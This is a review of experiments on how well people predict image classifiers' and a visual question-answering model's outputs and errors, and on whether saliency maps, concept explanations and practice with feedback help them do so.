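*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) proposed two tasks in which people predict how a 2016 model will answer questions about photographs. In one, called failure prediction, they predict whether the model will be correct, and in the other they guess its exact answer. The model answered 62.2% of the questions in a standard test correctly, compared with 83.3% for people. Its answers followed some odd but regular patterns. For example, it might give the dominant colour of the whole scene when asked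 about the colour of a small object, and it often answered "2" to counting questions.

The researchers first measured what people with no practice expect of such a model. In failure prediction, 88 people judged 1,000 pairs of photographs and questions and were right 59.88% of the time, slightly less than the 61.52% they would have scored by always expecting success. When successes and failures were weighted equally, people scored 54.24%, against 50% for always expecting success.

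The participants were too optimistic, expecting a correct answer on 75.46% of the pairs. Together, these figures imply that they expected the model to succeed on about 79% of the questions it got right and to fail on only about 30% of those it got wrong. Someone who predicted failure just as often, but at random, would have caught about 25% of the errors. The participants were especially overconfident about the model's counting, which was poor.

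On the exact-answer task, 173 participants guessed the model's answer correctly 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes", the model's most common answer, would have scored 15.79%. The researchers had paired 300 of these 1,000 photographs with random questions, most of them probably irrelevant to the picture. If the question asks what the people are doing and the photograph shows nobody, a person has no sensible answer of their own to use as a guess at the model's.

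### What fifty practice examples teach

In the main experiment, each participant worked on a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", across 100 photographs. The first 50 were practice and the last 50 were the test. After each practice guess, some participants learned what the model had done, while others got no feedback. Each condition had two participants for each of the seven questions.

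The follow-up paper of 2018 by Chandrasekaran and colleagues reports the same results for practice and adds conditions with explanations. The table shows accuracy on the test photographs:

| Condition | Will the model be correct? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "correct" | 58.29% | – |
| Always guessing the model's usual answer to the question | – | 31.43% |
| No feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
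| Practice with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Practice on groups of photographs that got the same answer | – | 41.6% |
| Practice with feedback, explanations throughout | No significant difference from practice alone | No significant difference from practice alone |
| Practice with feedback, explanations only during practice (2018) | No significant difference from practice alone | No significant difference from practice alone |
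| No feedback, explanations only during the test (2018) | No significant difference from no feedback | No significant difference from no feedback |

Practice raised accuracy by 13 points on failure prediction and by 30 points on exact answers. Part of the 30-point gain must come from learning what the model usually says. People discovered, for example, that it answers "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" rather than a clock time. But someone who learned only the usual answer to each question would have reached 31%, so the participants must also have learned how the answer changes with the photograph.

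The gain in failure prediction is harder to interpret, because participants could improve without learning which photographs the model gets wrong. Each participant saw only one question, so feedback quickly showed whether the model was generally good or bad at it. They could then answer "correct" every time if the model was good at the question and "wrong" every time if it was bad. The comparison with always saying "correct" does not rule this out.

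How people practised also affected how well they guessed the model's answers. Some practised on montages, sets of 4 to 16 photographs that the model had given the same answer. Seeing what the photographs had in common helped them during practice, when they guessed correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who practised on single photographs. In the test, which used single photographs, the montage group did worse, guessing correctly 41.6% of the time compared with 51.1% for the other group.

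People learned so much from fifty examples partly because this model failed so often. At the error rate in the failure-prediction task, a participant would see about 21 failures during practice, compared with two for a model that is wrong on 4% of its inputs. What people learn may still be useful when the model is replaced, however. In informal trials, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people's skill at predicting one question-answering model carried over to another.

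### Why the explanations added nothing

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves, the second showed the model's attention to each image region and each word of the question, and the third was a saliency map made with Grad-CAM. None significantly improved people's performance on either task beyond what practice achieved, and accuracy on exact answers was slightly lower with explanations than without.

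The 2017 experiment had only 14 people per condition and task, so it could easily have missed a benefit of a few points, though it probably would have detected one as large as the benefit of practice. Later experiments on maps, with other models and more participants, also include null results.

The researchers also trained programs to predict the model's failures, and the programs' scores help explain the result. A simple cut-off on the model's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, and a small neural network given the top five confidence values was right 61.43% of the time. Both scores are below the 62.66% that people reached without help, so the bar chart contained little that could have helped anyone.

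In the 2018 paper, a small network that received the question and general features of the photograph predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy. When Grad-CAM maps replaced the photograph's features, accuracy rose to 73.14%. So the maps did contain some information about failures, but the network had learned to use it from about 81,000 examples, while people had 50. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. One participant who had practised with explanations said that the model could look at the right spot and still answer wrongly.

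### What would change with an aligned model

None of these experiments measured strategy alignment or compared an aligned model with an ordinary one. Still, the "What is this?" result is consistent with the idea that alignment could help people predict the answers of an unfamiliar network if it made those answers more like the ones people give.

Another experiment by Dujmović and colleagues shows how much room there is for improvement. They chose 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, and offered people that label with three look-alike foils. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10%, which is below chance. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks. Unlike people, the ten networks labelled these patterns in much the same way after standard training,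 despite their different designs.

To test whether harmonization narrows this gap, researchers could score one set of "What is this?" answers against both an ordinary network and its harmonized version, so they wouldn't need to recruit a new group for every network. Patterns designed to fool the ordinary network would put it at a disadvantage, so unaltered photographs that both versions misclassify would make a fairer test.

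The practice results give less support to the idea that a model must be human-like to be predictable. The question-answering model named the colour of grass in photographs without any grass, which no person would do. People still learned to anticipate many of its answers because its habits were regular. An aligned model might be easier to predict at first but lose that advantage as people get used to the ordinary one. To test this, an experimenter would have to let separate groups practise on each model and compare their guesses on error trials before and after practice.

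## Experiments that teach with saliency maps and test on new images

People have learned about a model from saliency maps only if they can apply what they learned to images without maps. To test this, experimenters show people training images with maps beside them, then remove the maps and ask them to guess the model's output for new images. Yang and colleagues left the map on display during the guess, so their experiments measured how people read a map, not what they had learned about the model.

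### Why experimenters hide the map

A saliency map shown with a test image can reveal the classifier's output. Colin and colleagues describe an imaginary attribution method whose maps encode only that output. It might shade the left half of the picture for "husky" and the right half for "wolf". People would soon predict every output without learning anything about how the classifier works. Testing people on images without maps removes this shortcut, so they can do well only by finding a rule in the training images that also holds for new ones.

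Hase and Bansal introduced this separation in 2020 for models that classify film reviews and tables of personal data. Their 32 students guessed a model's outputs, studied explanations of other examples, and then guessed again. LIME, a method that lists the input features that counted most, raised the share of correct guesses on the tabular data by 11 points. No method clearly helped with the reviews.

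Colin and colleagues saw two flaws in this procedure. Everyone guessed without explanations first and with them second, so improvement from practice could look like a benefit of the explanations. The training examples also included the true labels, which could bias people's guesses. In their own experiment, each person took part in only one condition and saw the model's outputs without the true labels.

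*ConSim* uses the same sequence with a language model instead of a person, which makes it easier to run at scale. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends that work, warns that language models can make their predictions without using the explanations. Their scores are therefore a poor substitute for experiments on people.

### Six kinds of map and three tasks

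Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online. They excluded anyone who failed a practice task, a quiz about the instructions, or a check question that repeated a training image while its answer was still available. That left 723 people, about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five training images with the model's outputs, then guessed its outputs for seven new images. They could look back at the training images during the test, so they had less to remember.

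Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no maps, and six saw maps from one attribution method each:

- Saliency, the plain gradient for each pixel
- Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the photograph
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies
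- Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network and gives coarse, blurry maps
- Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes

The last group saw a control map, which marks whatever stands out in the photograph and does not depend on the model. If overlays help simply by making people look harder, the control map should help too.

The tasks differed in what the model relied on:

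- **Huskies and wolves.** InceptionV1 (2014) had learned from biased photographs and went by the background, snow or grass, instead of the animal. It was wrong on half the images that people saw.
- **Leaves.** A classifier separated two plant families whose leaves people cannot tell apart by shape. It seemed to use the veins or the edges. The participants were not botanists.
- **Foxes.** ResNet-50 (2015) labelled ImageNet photographs "red fox" or "kit fox", and was again wrong on half of those shown.

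With Grad-CAM maps on huskies and wolves, prediction match in the three rounds was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, an average of 82.5%. Without maps, it was 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. The utility score is the ratio of the averages, 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34.

The table gives each group's average prediction match and, in brackets, the utility scores that Colin and colleagues published. An asterisk marks the methods that were significantly better than no map.

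| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13)* | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11)* | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20)* | 85.0% (1.13)* | 55.6% (0.93) |
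| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

In the husky and wolf task, the best maps raised the share of model outputs that people predicted correctly by 21 percentage points. Colin and colleagues did not report results separately for the model's errors, but half the images were ones it got wrong. Even if people had predicted every correct output, an overall score of 82.5% would mean they predicted at least about 65% of the errors. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw maps while guessing predicted only 47% of errors. So people can learn to predict many of a model's failures, even when its strategy is nothing like their own, as it was here. It helped that this strategy could be put in a few words, such as "snow means wolf".

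The gain on leaves was about ten percentage points at best. The utility score makes this gain look smaller because it divides by people's accuracy without maps, so its maximum is lower when they already do well. Perfect prediction would have scored 1.33 on leaves but 1.62 on huskies and wolves. The best maps closed about 40% of the gap to perfect prediction on leaves and 54% on huskies and wolves.

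No method helped on foxes. Four of the six groups with maps scored at least three points below the group without maps, though the differences were not statistically significant. With 30 people making 21 guesses each, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is at least five points, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since control maps lowered prediction match by three or four points on two tasks and raised it slightly on the third. The control results make it unlikely, though, that the gains on the first two tasks came just from having something extra to look at.

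### Why the maps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the failure on foxes. One was that the maps were unfaithful, meaning they did not accurately reflect what drove the model's output. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the pixels with the highest importance in a map and recorded how far the model's score fell. The fox maps were no less faithful than the others. Across methods, more faithful maps were if anything less useful, and two other measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better.

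The six methods also differ in how sharp, noisy and cluttered their maps look, and any of these differences could hide an effect of faithfulness, so the results don't show that people learn just as well from inaccurate maps. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only accuracy. They showed 200 people artificial curves, each containing a peak or a valley that determined a simulated classifier's label. Random wiggles of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find without a heatmap. The heatmap stayed visible during the test but could not reveal the answer, because it marked only the location of the feature, not whether it was a peak or a valley.

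When the heatmap lay exactly over the feature, people matched 69% of the labels. With 85% overlap they matched 62.5%, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a real drop. With 70% overlap they matched 54%, and with 55% overlap 52.5%, both close to chance. Baer and colleagues suggest there is a threshold below which hardly anyone learns to predict well. Differences in faithfulness may have mattered less in the earlier experiment because its photographs contained much more information people could use than these curves did.

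Another possible reason was that the maps were too complicated. Colin and colleagues estimated a map's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG, since simpler pictures make smaller files. On huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful. There was no clear pattern on leaves, and the fox maps were not unusually complex.

The remaining explanation was that the highlighted regions look too similar in the two classes. Colin and colleagues cut out patches around the points that each method rated most important and compared them between the two classes. They used LPIPS, a measure that approximates how similar two pictures look to people, converted so that higher scores mean greater similarity. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. The researchers suggest that above some level of similarity, maps stop helping,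 however faithful or simple they are.

The results on leaves do not fit this well. Integrated Gradients scored 0.41, as high as any method scored on foxes, yet its maps significantly improved people's guesses. Gradient × Input, which had the highest score of all, hardly helped. The three tasks also differ in the network, the share of errors and how familiar people are with the subject, so comparing them cannot show that similarity is what matters.

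### Where the model looks and what it uses there

The similarity test supports Colin and colleagues' more general argument that a saliency map shows where the evidence for an output lies, but not what property of that region served as evidence. The location was enough for huskies and wolves because people can see the snow in the highlighted background. Location alone helps little with red foxes and kit foxes, because their ears and muzzles are in the same places. Colin and colleagues' 2026 comparison of vision transformers is consistent with this distinction.

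If maps fail because of the missing information, supplying it should help most on the fox task. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) ran the same three tasks with explanations that show both which regions of an image matter and what the network detects in them. The method collects images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and looks for patterns of internal activity that recur across the crops. It treats each pattern as a "concept" and illustrates it with the crops that express it most strongly. It then ranks the concepts by how much the network's output varies when each one changes, and makes a separate saliency map for each.

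In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map only highlighted part of the picture. CRAFT identified two concepts, which the researchers interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people using shovels.

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
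| Concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The utility scores in the table contradict the prediction. Concepts helped most on huskies and wolves, where the location alone should have been nearly enough, and raised the average prediction match to 94%. They beat the best ordinary maps by about one point on leaves and did not help on foxes.

This does not refute the argument, because crops of fox ears may be no easier to interpret than highlighted fox ears. But the fox task may also be hard because ResNet-50's errors on foxes follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples, whatever explanations came with them. The researchers could check this by giving people many more examples, or by training a simple program on the same 15 images and testing whether it can predict the network's answers.

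A newer experiment, *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), gave people an explicit rule by turning the decisions of a vision transformer (ViT-B/16, 2020) into scorecards. Each scorecard divides the image into recurring components and awards points for each one that covers enough of the picture. The "school bus" card requires 5 points. One photograph of a bus scored 14, while an ambulance scored 2 for its wheels. Across twenty ImageNet categories, the cards matched 98.4% of the network's decisions, with acceptances and rejections weighted equally.

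For each of three categories, thirty people studied a scorecard with six solved examples and then guessed whether the network would accept new photographs. Their guesses matched the network's decisions 60.4% of the time across 24 photographs, compared with 50% expected by chance and 87.5% for someone who applied the cards perfectly. On the three photographs that the network rejected but the cards accepted, people matched the network only 30% of the time. This suggests that they learned something from the cards, including the cards' mistakes.

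The photographs included many look-alikes, so the task was harder than ordinary use. But someone who knew the three categories and answered "yes" only to true members would also have matched 21 of the 24. Tredowicz and colleagues compared people's answers only with chance, so it is unclear whether the scorecards taught them more than the category name alone would have.

### Whether maps help by surprising people

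The results of Colin and colleagues also fit the Bayesian account of Yang and colleagues, in which a map is informative when it differs from the one people would have drawn. The same idea could apply to learning. When a map highlights the snow, people learn that the network does not classify wolves as they do, but a map that highlights a fox's face only confirms what they already assumed.

Huskies and foxes cannot separate this surprise account from the argument about where and what. The husky maps were surprising, and the regions they highlighted looked different in the two classes. The fox maps probably fell where people expected, and the highlighted regions looked alike. To separate the accounts, researchers would need tasks in which these two properties come apart:

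| | Highlighted regions look different in the two classes | Highlighted regions look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **People did not expect them** | Huskies and wolves: both accounts imply a benefit | Surprise account: people foresee more errors. Where-and-what account: no benefit |
| **People expected them** | Surprise account: no benefit. Where-and-what account: a benefit | Foxes: neither account implies a benefit |

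For example, a network might tell two birds apart by the colour of the beak, which people already expect it to use, or two dog breeds by faint differences in the grass. In the second case, people who saw the maps would learn to stop expecting the network to name the true breed, but they would not know what answer to expect instead. They might predict more of the network's errors and fewer of its correct answers, so experimenters would have to score the two separately.

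The researchers would also need to measure which regions people expect the network to use. They could do this with Yang and colleagues' drawing task, by having people mark those regions before seeing any maps. They could then calculate how much each training map differs from the drawings, and test whether this difference or LPIPS better predicts what people learn.

The leaf task comes closest to one of the missing cases. The patches that Integrated Gradients highlighted looked as similar to one another as those on foxes, but few people without botanical training would expect a classifier to rely on veins. Its maps helped, which slightly favours the surprise account. The weak result for Gradient × Input, whose patches looked even more alike, is evidence against it.

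Both accounts imply that a harmonized model's saliency maps would add little on a task like the one with foxes, but none of these experiments used such a model.

### Noticing features without foreseeing outputs

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured separately what people notice about a network and how well they predict it. They trained a VGG16 (2014) to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs and deliberately left it below the best performance then possible. Sixty-four people with a technical background predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 test photographs. Each test photograph appeared beside 12 similar training photographs with the network's results, six correct and six wrong. Half the participants saw saliency maps on these examples, but nobody saw a map of the test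 photograph. Half of those who saw maps and half of those who didn't were also shown the network's scores for its top ten labels.

People who saw maps predicted the network's output correctly on 60.7% of the test photographs, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. The scores made no significant difference.

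The paper gives two sets of figures for the network's errors, one averaged over all participants and the other in a passage about people who had maps. Together with the overall results, they make it possible to work out how each group did:

| Test photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network correctly reported the animal (6) | 79% | 80% |
| Network reported an animal that was not there (4) | 45% | 49% |
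| Network missed an animal that was there (4) | 30% | 44% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from error trials. Prediction match on correct trials did not fall, as it should have if the maps had only made people more doubtful of the network in general. But the largest gain rests on four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome. Even with maps, people did worse than chance on both kinds of error.

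Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. For every test photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Of the features listed by participants who saw maps, 84% were ones a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 55% for participants who saw no maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that maps helped people learn about some features the network responds to. However, they measured whether people named features of this kind, not whether each feature affected the output.

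To predict what the network will do with a horse standing in tall grass, people need to know that legs matter, how much the score drops when the legs are hidden, and whether a visible mane makes up for it. Maps are least helpful for objects the network misses, because a network that detects little evidence of a cat produces a map with little on it. Maps also cannot mark causes that affect the whole picture, such as poor contrast or lighting. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from such causes, and people who saw maps mentioned background and colour less often for horse photographs.

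## Experiments that show the map during the guess, and a review of 68 studies

People who work with a classifier usually see the saliency map for the picture they are judging, not for earlier ones. Experiments that show the map during the guess are closer to this situation than experiments that hide it, and they need no training phase. Their main flaw is that the map can reveal the label.

### How a map gives away the label

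Most attribution methods explain one label at a time, so the map depends on which label the model chose. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle and the map highlights the bicycle, a viewer can tell that the model probably answered "bicycle". This hint doesn't help in ordinary use, where the system displays its answer anyway.

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) measured how much a map reveals about the label it explains. Participants saw an animal photograph with four maps, each for a different one of the network's leading labels, and picked the map for the true animal. The network, a VGG-16 (2014), classified 96.6% of such photographs correctly. Participants picked the right map 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM but only 22.2% of the time with Integrated Gradients (chance was 25%). Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents.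 If the difference is real, an experiment that compares attribution methods while showing people the maps is partly comparing how much each method's maps reveal about the label.

One remedy is to use a map that cannot contain the answer, like the heatmaps of Baer and colleagues. Even with fully accurate heatmaps, some participants predicted well while others stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw these accurate heatmaps could describe the rule afterwards, and some participants in the experiment predicted well but described a wrong rule. People can therefore predict a classifier's answers without being able to say what those answers depend on.

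### Naming the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers ImageNet photographs, told them that a classifier had mislabeled each one, and asked them which wrong label it had given. The classifier had 78.67% accuracy. Workers saw each photograph's true label and five options, which were the classifier's answer and four random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps for each photograph, made with three attribution methods.

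In the first experiment, workers picked the classifier's answer 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, though, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and different workers in each. Maps again lowered accuracy, from 73% to 63%.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause. The results of the second experiment were:

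| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles something else | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The classifier named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The classifier went by the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| ImageNet's own label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Nearly all of the overall loss came from errors on look-alikes. People did well on these without maps, probably because one option resembled the object and the four random ones did not. A map centred on the object doesn't help people make this comparison and may distract them from it. The gain from maps was small and not statistically significant when the classifier named another object in the picture, which is where leakage should have helped most.

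Errors that came from the setting are more puzzling, because a map that highlights the background might be expected to help with them. In one, the classifier answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom without a curtain. Such maps did help when Colin and colleagues taught people about huskies and wolves, but their participants studied 15 examples of a single rule. Shen and Huang's workers faced a different error in each photograph and got no feedback. The result comes from only 18 photographs, although the first experiment found a similar loss.

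Shen and Huang do not know why the maps did harm. They suggest that attribution methods may capture too little of the model's behaviour, that a heatmap may be a poor format, or that the methods may work badly on images the classifier gets wrong. Showing five maps at once may also have confused people.

The true label was never among the options, so workers did not have to work out that the classifier had erred. When Yang and colleagues included the true label, maps improved prediction match on error trials. The experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that maps help people recognize that the classifier has erred more than they help people predict which wrong answer it will give.

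### Picking a map when the labels are hidden

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the labels to keep people from relying on prior knowledge. It tested four kinds of explanation in 19 experiments with 50 people each, 950 in all. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and BagNet (2019), a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two came from ProtoPNet (2019) and ProtoTree (2021), networks that compare parts of an image with patches from their training photographs.

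In the main task, people saw a photograph with four explanations, each for a different unnamed label, and chose the one for the correct label. When the explanations were heatmaps, they also chose the one for the model's answer. Because the labels were unnamed, people could not pick the label they would have given the photograph themselves. They had to choose using only the explanations, so Kim and colleagues could compare the results only with the 25% expected by chance.

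| Heatmaps | Found the correct label, model right | Found the correct label, model wrong | Found the model's answer, model right | Found the model's answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, bird species | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

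The Grad-CAM results on birds show how predicting a model's output differs from noticing its failure. When the model was wrong, people identified its answer more than half the time, but they identified the correct label only about as often as they would have by guessing. The map for the model's answer probably looked the most convincing of the four, so many people took it for the map of the true species.

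BagNet always outputs the label whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so people could predict its answer just by finding the reddest map. They succeeded on half of the birds the network got right and 30% of those it got wrong, which suggests that the maps for its leading labels look much alike.

In another task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Across the four kinds of explanation, they believed 66% to 76% of the correct predictions and 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation persuades people the model is right. Because nobody judged predictions without an explanation, the experiment cannot distinguish this from a general habit of trusting computers. Even with the explanations, people had trouble telling correct predictions from wrong ones, believing the correct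 ones only 2 to 20 percentage points more often, depending on the method and the photographs.

Networks that compare image patches allow a rare direct test of whether a model's matches between specific parts of images also look like matches to a person. People rated how similar the matched patches looked, and for ProtoTree their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises two objections, neither of which affects the heatmap results: such fine-grained ratings are unreliable, and *HIVE* presented the patches differently from the way these networks use them.

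### Judging whether a displayed label is right

When people can see the model's answer, a map can't give it away, and their task is to decide whether the answer is correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay participants. Each saw photographs with the top label from a ResNet-34 (2015) and the network's confidence in that label. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best preserves the model's answer. Others saw a control map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training photographs from the predicted category that were most similar to the picture, according to the network.

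One third of the photographs were ones the network had classified correctly, one third were natural errors, and one third were images with small adversarial changes that caused errors. People judged this many of the labels correctly:

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
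| Control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. The ImageNet groups scored only modestly higher, and all the dog groups scored lower. On ImageNet, people did not do significantly better or worse with real maps than with the control map. On dogs, they did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps than with no map.

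Heatmaps do better when the results are reweighted to match how often each kind of natural photograph occurs. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps then beat an automatic cut-off on the network's confidence by six to eight points, while people who saw only the confidence score beat it by four. But the control map was among the heatmaps that achieved this, so the extra gain need not come from anything people learned about the network. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with the control map tended to reject more labels, which helps whenever the network is wrong.

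The similar photographs helped on ImageNet because they could show people that the label was wrong. The network once called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", and the photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. A Grad-CAM map often highlights the main object whether or not the label is right. With dogs, the similar photographs often showed a breed that looked nearly the same, and most people could not tell the two apart.

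The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM maps judged 68% of the labels correctly, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar photographs. The groups are tiny, but the results show no sign that expertise makes the maps helpful.

### Why a plausible map is a poor guide to usefulness

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether maps that look plausible, because they cover the object the label names, are also more useful. For 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection, they correlated each map's overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object with how often participants judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For the other combinations of method and collection, correlations on this and two similar measures were between −0.12 and 0.07.

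Even the best of these correlations would explain only about 5% of the variation between photographs. However, as few as two people viewed each combination of photograph and map, and such noisy averages make any correlation look weaker than it is. On the other hand, the comparison included only photographs with correct labels. A reassuring map leads people to accept the label, which would be harmful on error trials, so a plausible map could be even less useful overall than the correlations imply.

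Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between overlap and people's confidence in a prediction. This counts against the idea that a well-placed map reassures people, at least when they cannot see the label it is meant to justify. Accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same when the researchers revealed the true label in the ImageNet version of the main task. They suggest that knowing the label made people prefer maps that fit the object closely, even though a close fit was a poor clue to the right answer.

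Boxes around whole objects are also a crude substitute for human importance maps. None of these experiments measured the correlation between ClickMe maps and what people could predict, so the results are only indirect evidence about strategy alignment.

Plausible maps can mislead researchers as well as users. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on its training data. The paper compares such maps to edge detection, which outlines objects without any trained model. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how a researcher sees a map that covers the object and concludes that the method works, although the network may be using something else.

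In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), fifty online workers looked at maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and they were very confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones.

### What 68 studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews the experiments on saliency maps published up to February 2024. It covers 68 studies from 52 publications, including most of the experiments on maps described so far. In 37 studies, participants had a task about the model, such as predicting its output or finding a bias. In 27, they had a task about the image, such as diagnosing a disease with the model's help. The other four studies had both kinds of task.

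Forty-seven studies compared maps with no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of them, worsened it in 14 and made no difference in 33. The counts overlap because a study can find a benefit in one condition and none in another. In a count from the review's table of individual studies, which lists slightly more comparisons than its text, maps brought some benefit in 21 of 32 studies with tasks about the model, but in only 5 of 15 with tasks about the image.

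A count like this doesn't show how large the effects are. Müller did not exclude studies for weak methods, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The table also lists the *HIVE* experiments as showing a benefit, though they compared people's performance only with chance.

Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias, such as a model's reliance on the background. They generally did not help people classify everyday photographs or medical scans. But they did help people learn to tell similar categories apart, such as butterfly species, when shown as feedback during training.

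### Why the benefit falls on error trials

Müller concludes that, in tasks about the model, maps usually helped only when the model was wrong. When it was right, they made no difference or did harm. The review doesn't count the studies that show this pattern. It cites four main ones. One is about a model that answers questions about images, one is about how AI developers say they look for bugs, and two come from the group that includes Yang and Folke. The evidence is therefore narrower than the size of the review suggests. But the small benefit in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, an experiment by a different group, also came almost entirely from trials where the model was wrong.

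Tasks about the image showed the reverse. For instance, maps helped doctors grade an eye disease only when the model was right. A map helps a doctor find signs of disease when it points to the right spot, but it helps someone predict a model's mistake when it points to a strange one.

Like Yang and colleagues, Müller thinks maps help on error trials because they counteract belief projection. Müller suspects that in the studies where maps did not help with errors, including Shen and Huang's, *HIVE* and the fox task of Colin and colleagues, the maps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong.

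A model whose maps always look human would produce more cases of this kind. Alignment might also remove the errors that maps expose best, by stopping a model from relying on snow or bathroom tiles. The remaining errors would include many confusions between look-alikes, where maps hurt people's guesses most in Shen and Huang's experiments. The model would make fewer mistakes, but its maps would be less useful for predicting them. No study in the review tested this with a harmonized model.

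Other studies that Müller describes give some support to the worry that maps can reassure people even when a model is wrong. Ray and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a question-answering model to be correct when its map pointed to relevant parts of the picture. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could lead people to agree with a model whether it was right or wrong. But when Ray and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict which image a model would pick, maps helped only if people had rated them highly, and poorly rated maps lowered accuracy. A plausible map can therefore be better than a confusing one, even if it does a poor job of warning people about the model's errors.

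### Why the attribution method mattered so little

Müller expected the choice of attribution method to matter more than it did, but the review's figures are mixed. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a saliency map, 18 found a difference in performance, 9 found none and 11 did not report a comparison. The clearest differences came from tasks in which people had to recognise an object from only the fragments that a method had marked as important, so the method determined how much of the picture they could see. In most other tasks the method mattered less, and even deliberately distorted maps often did little harm. For example, people estimated the age of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps.

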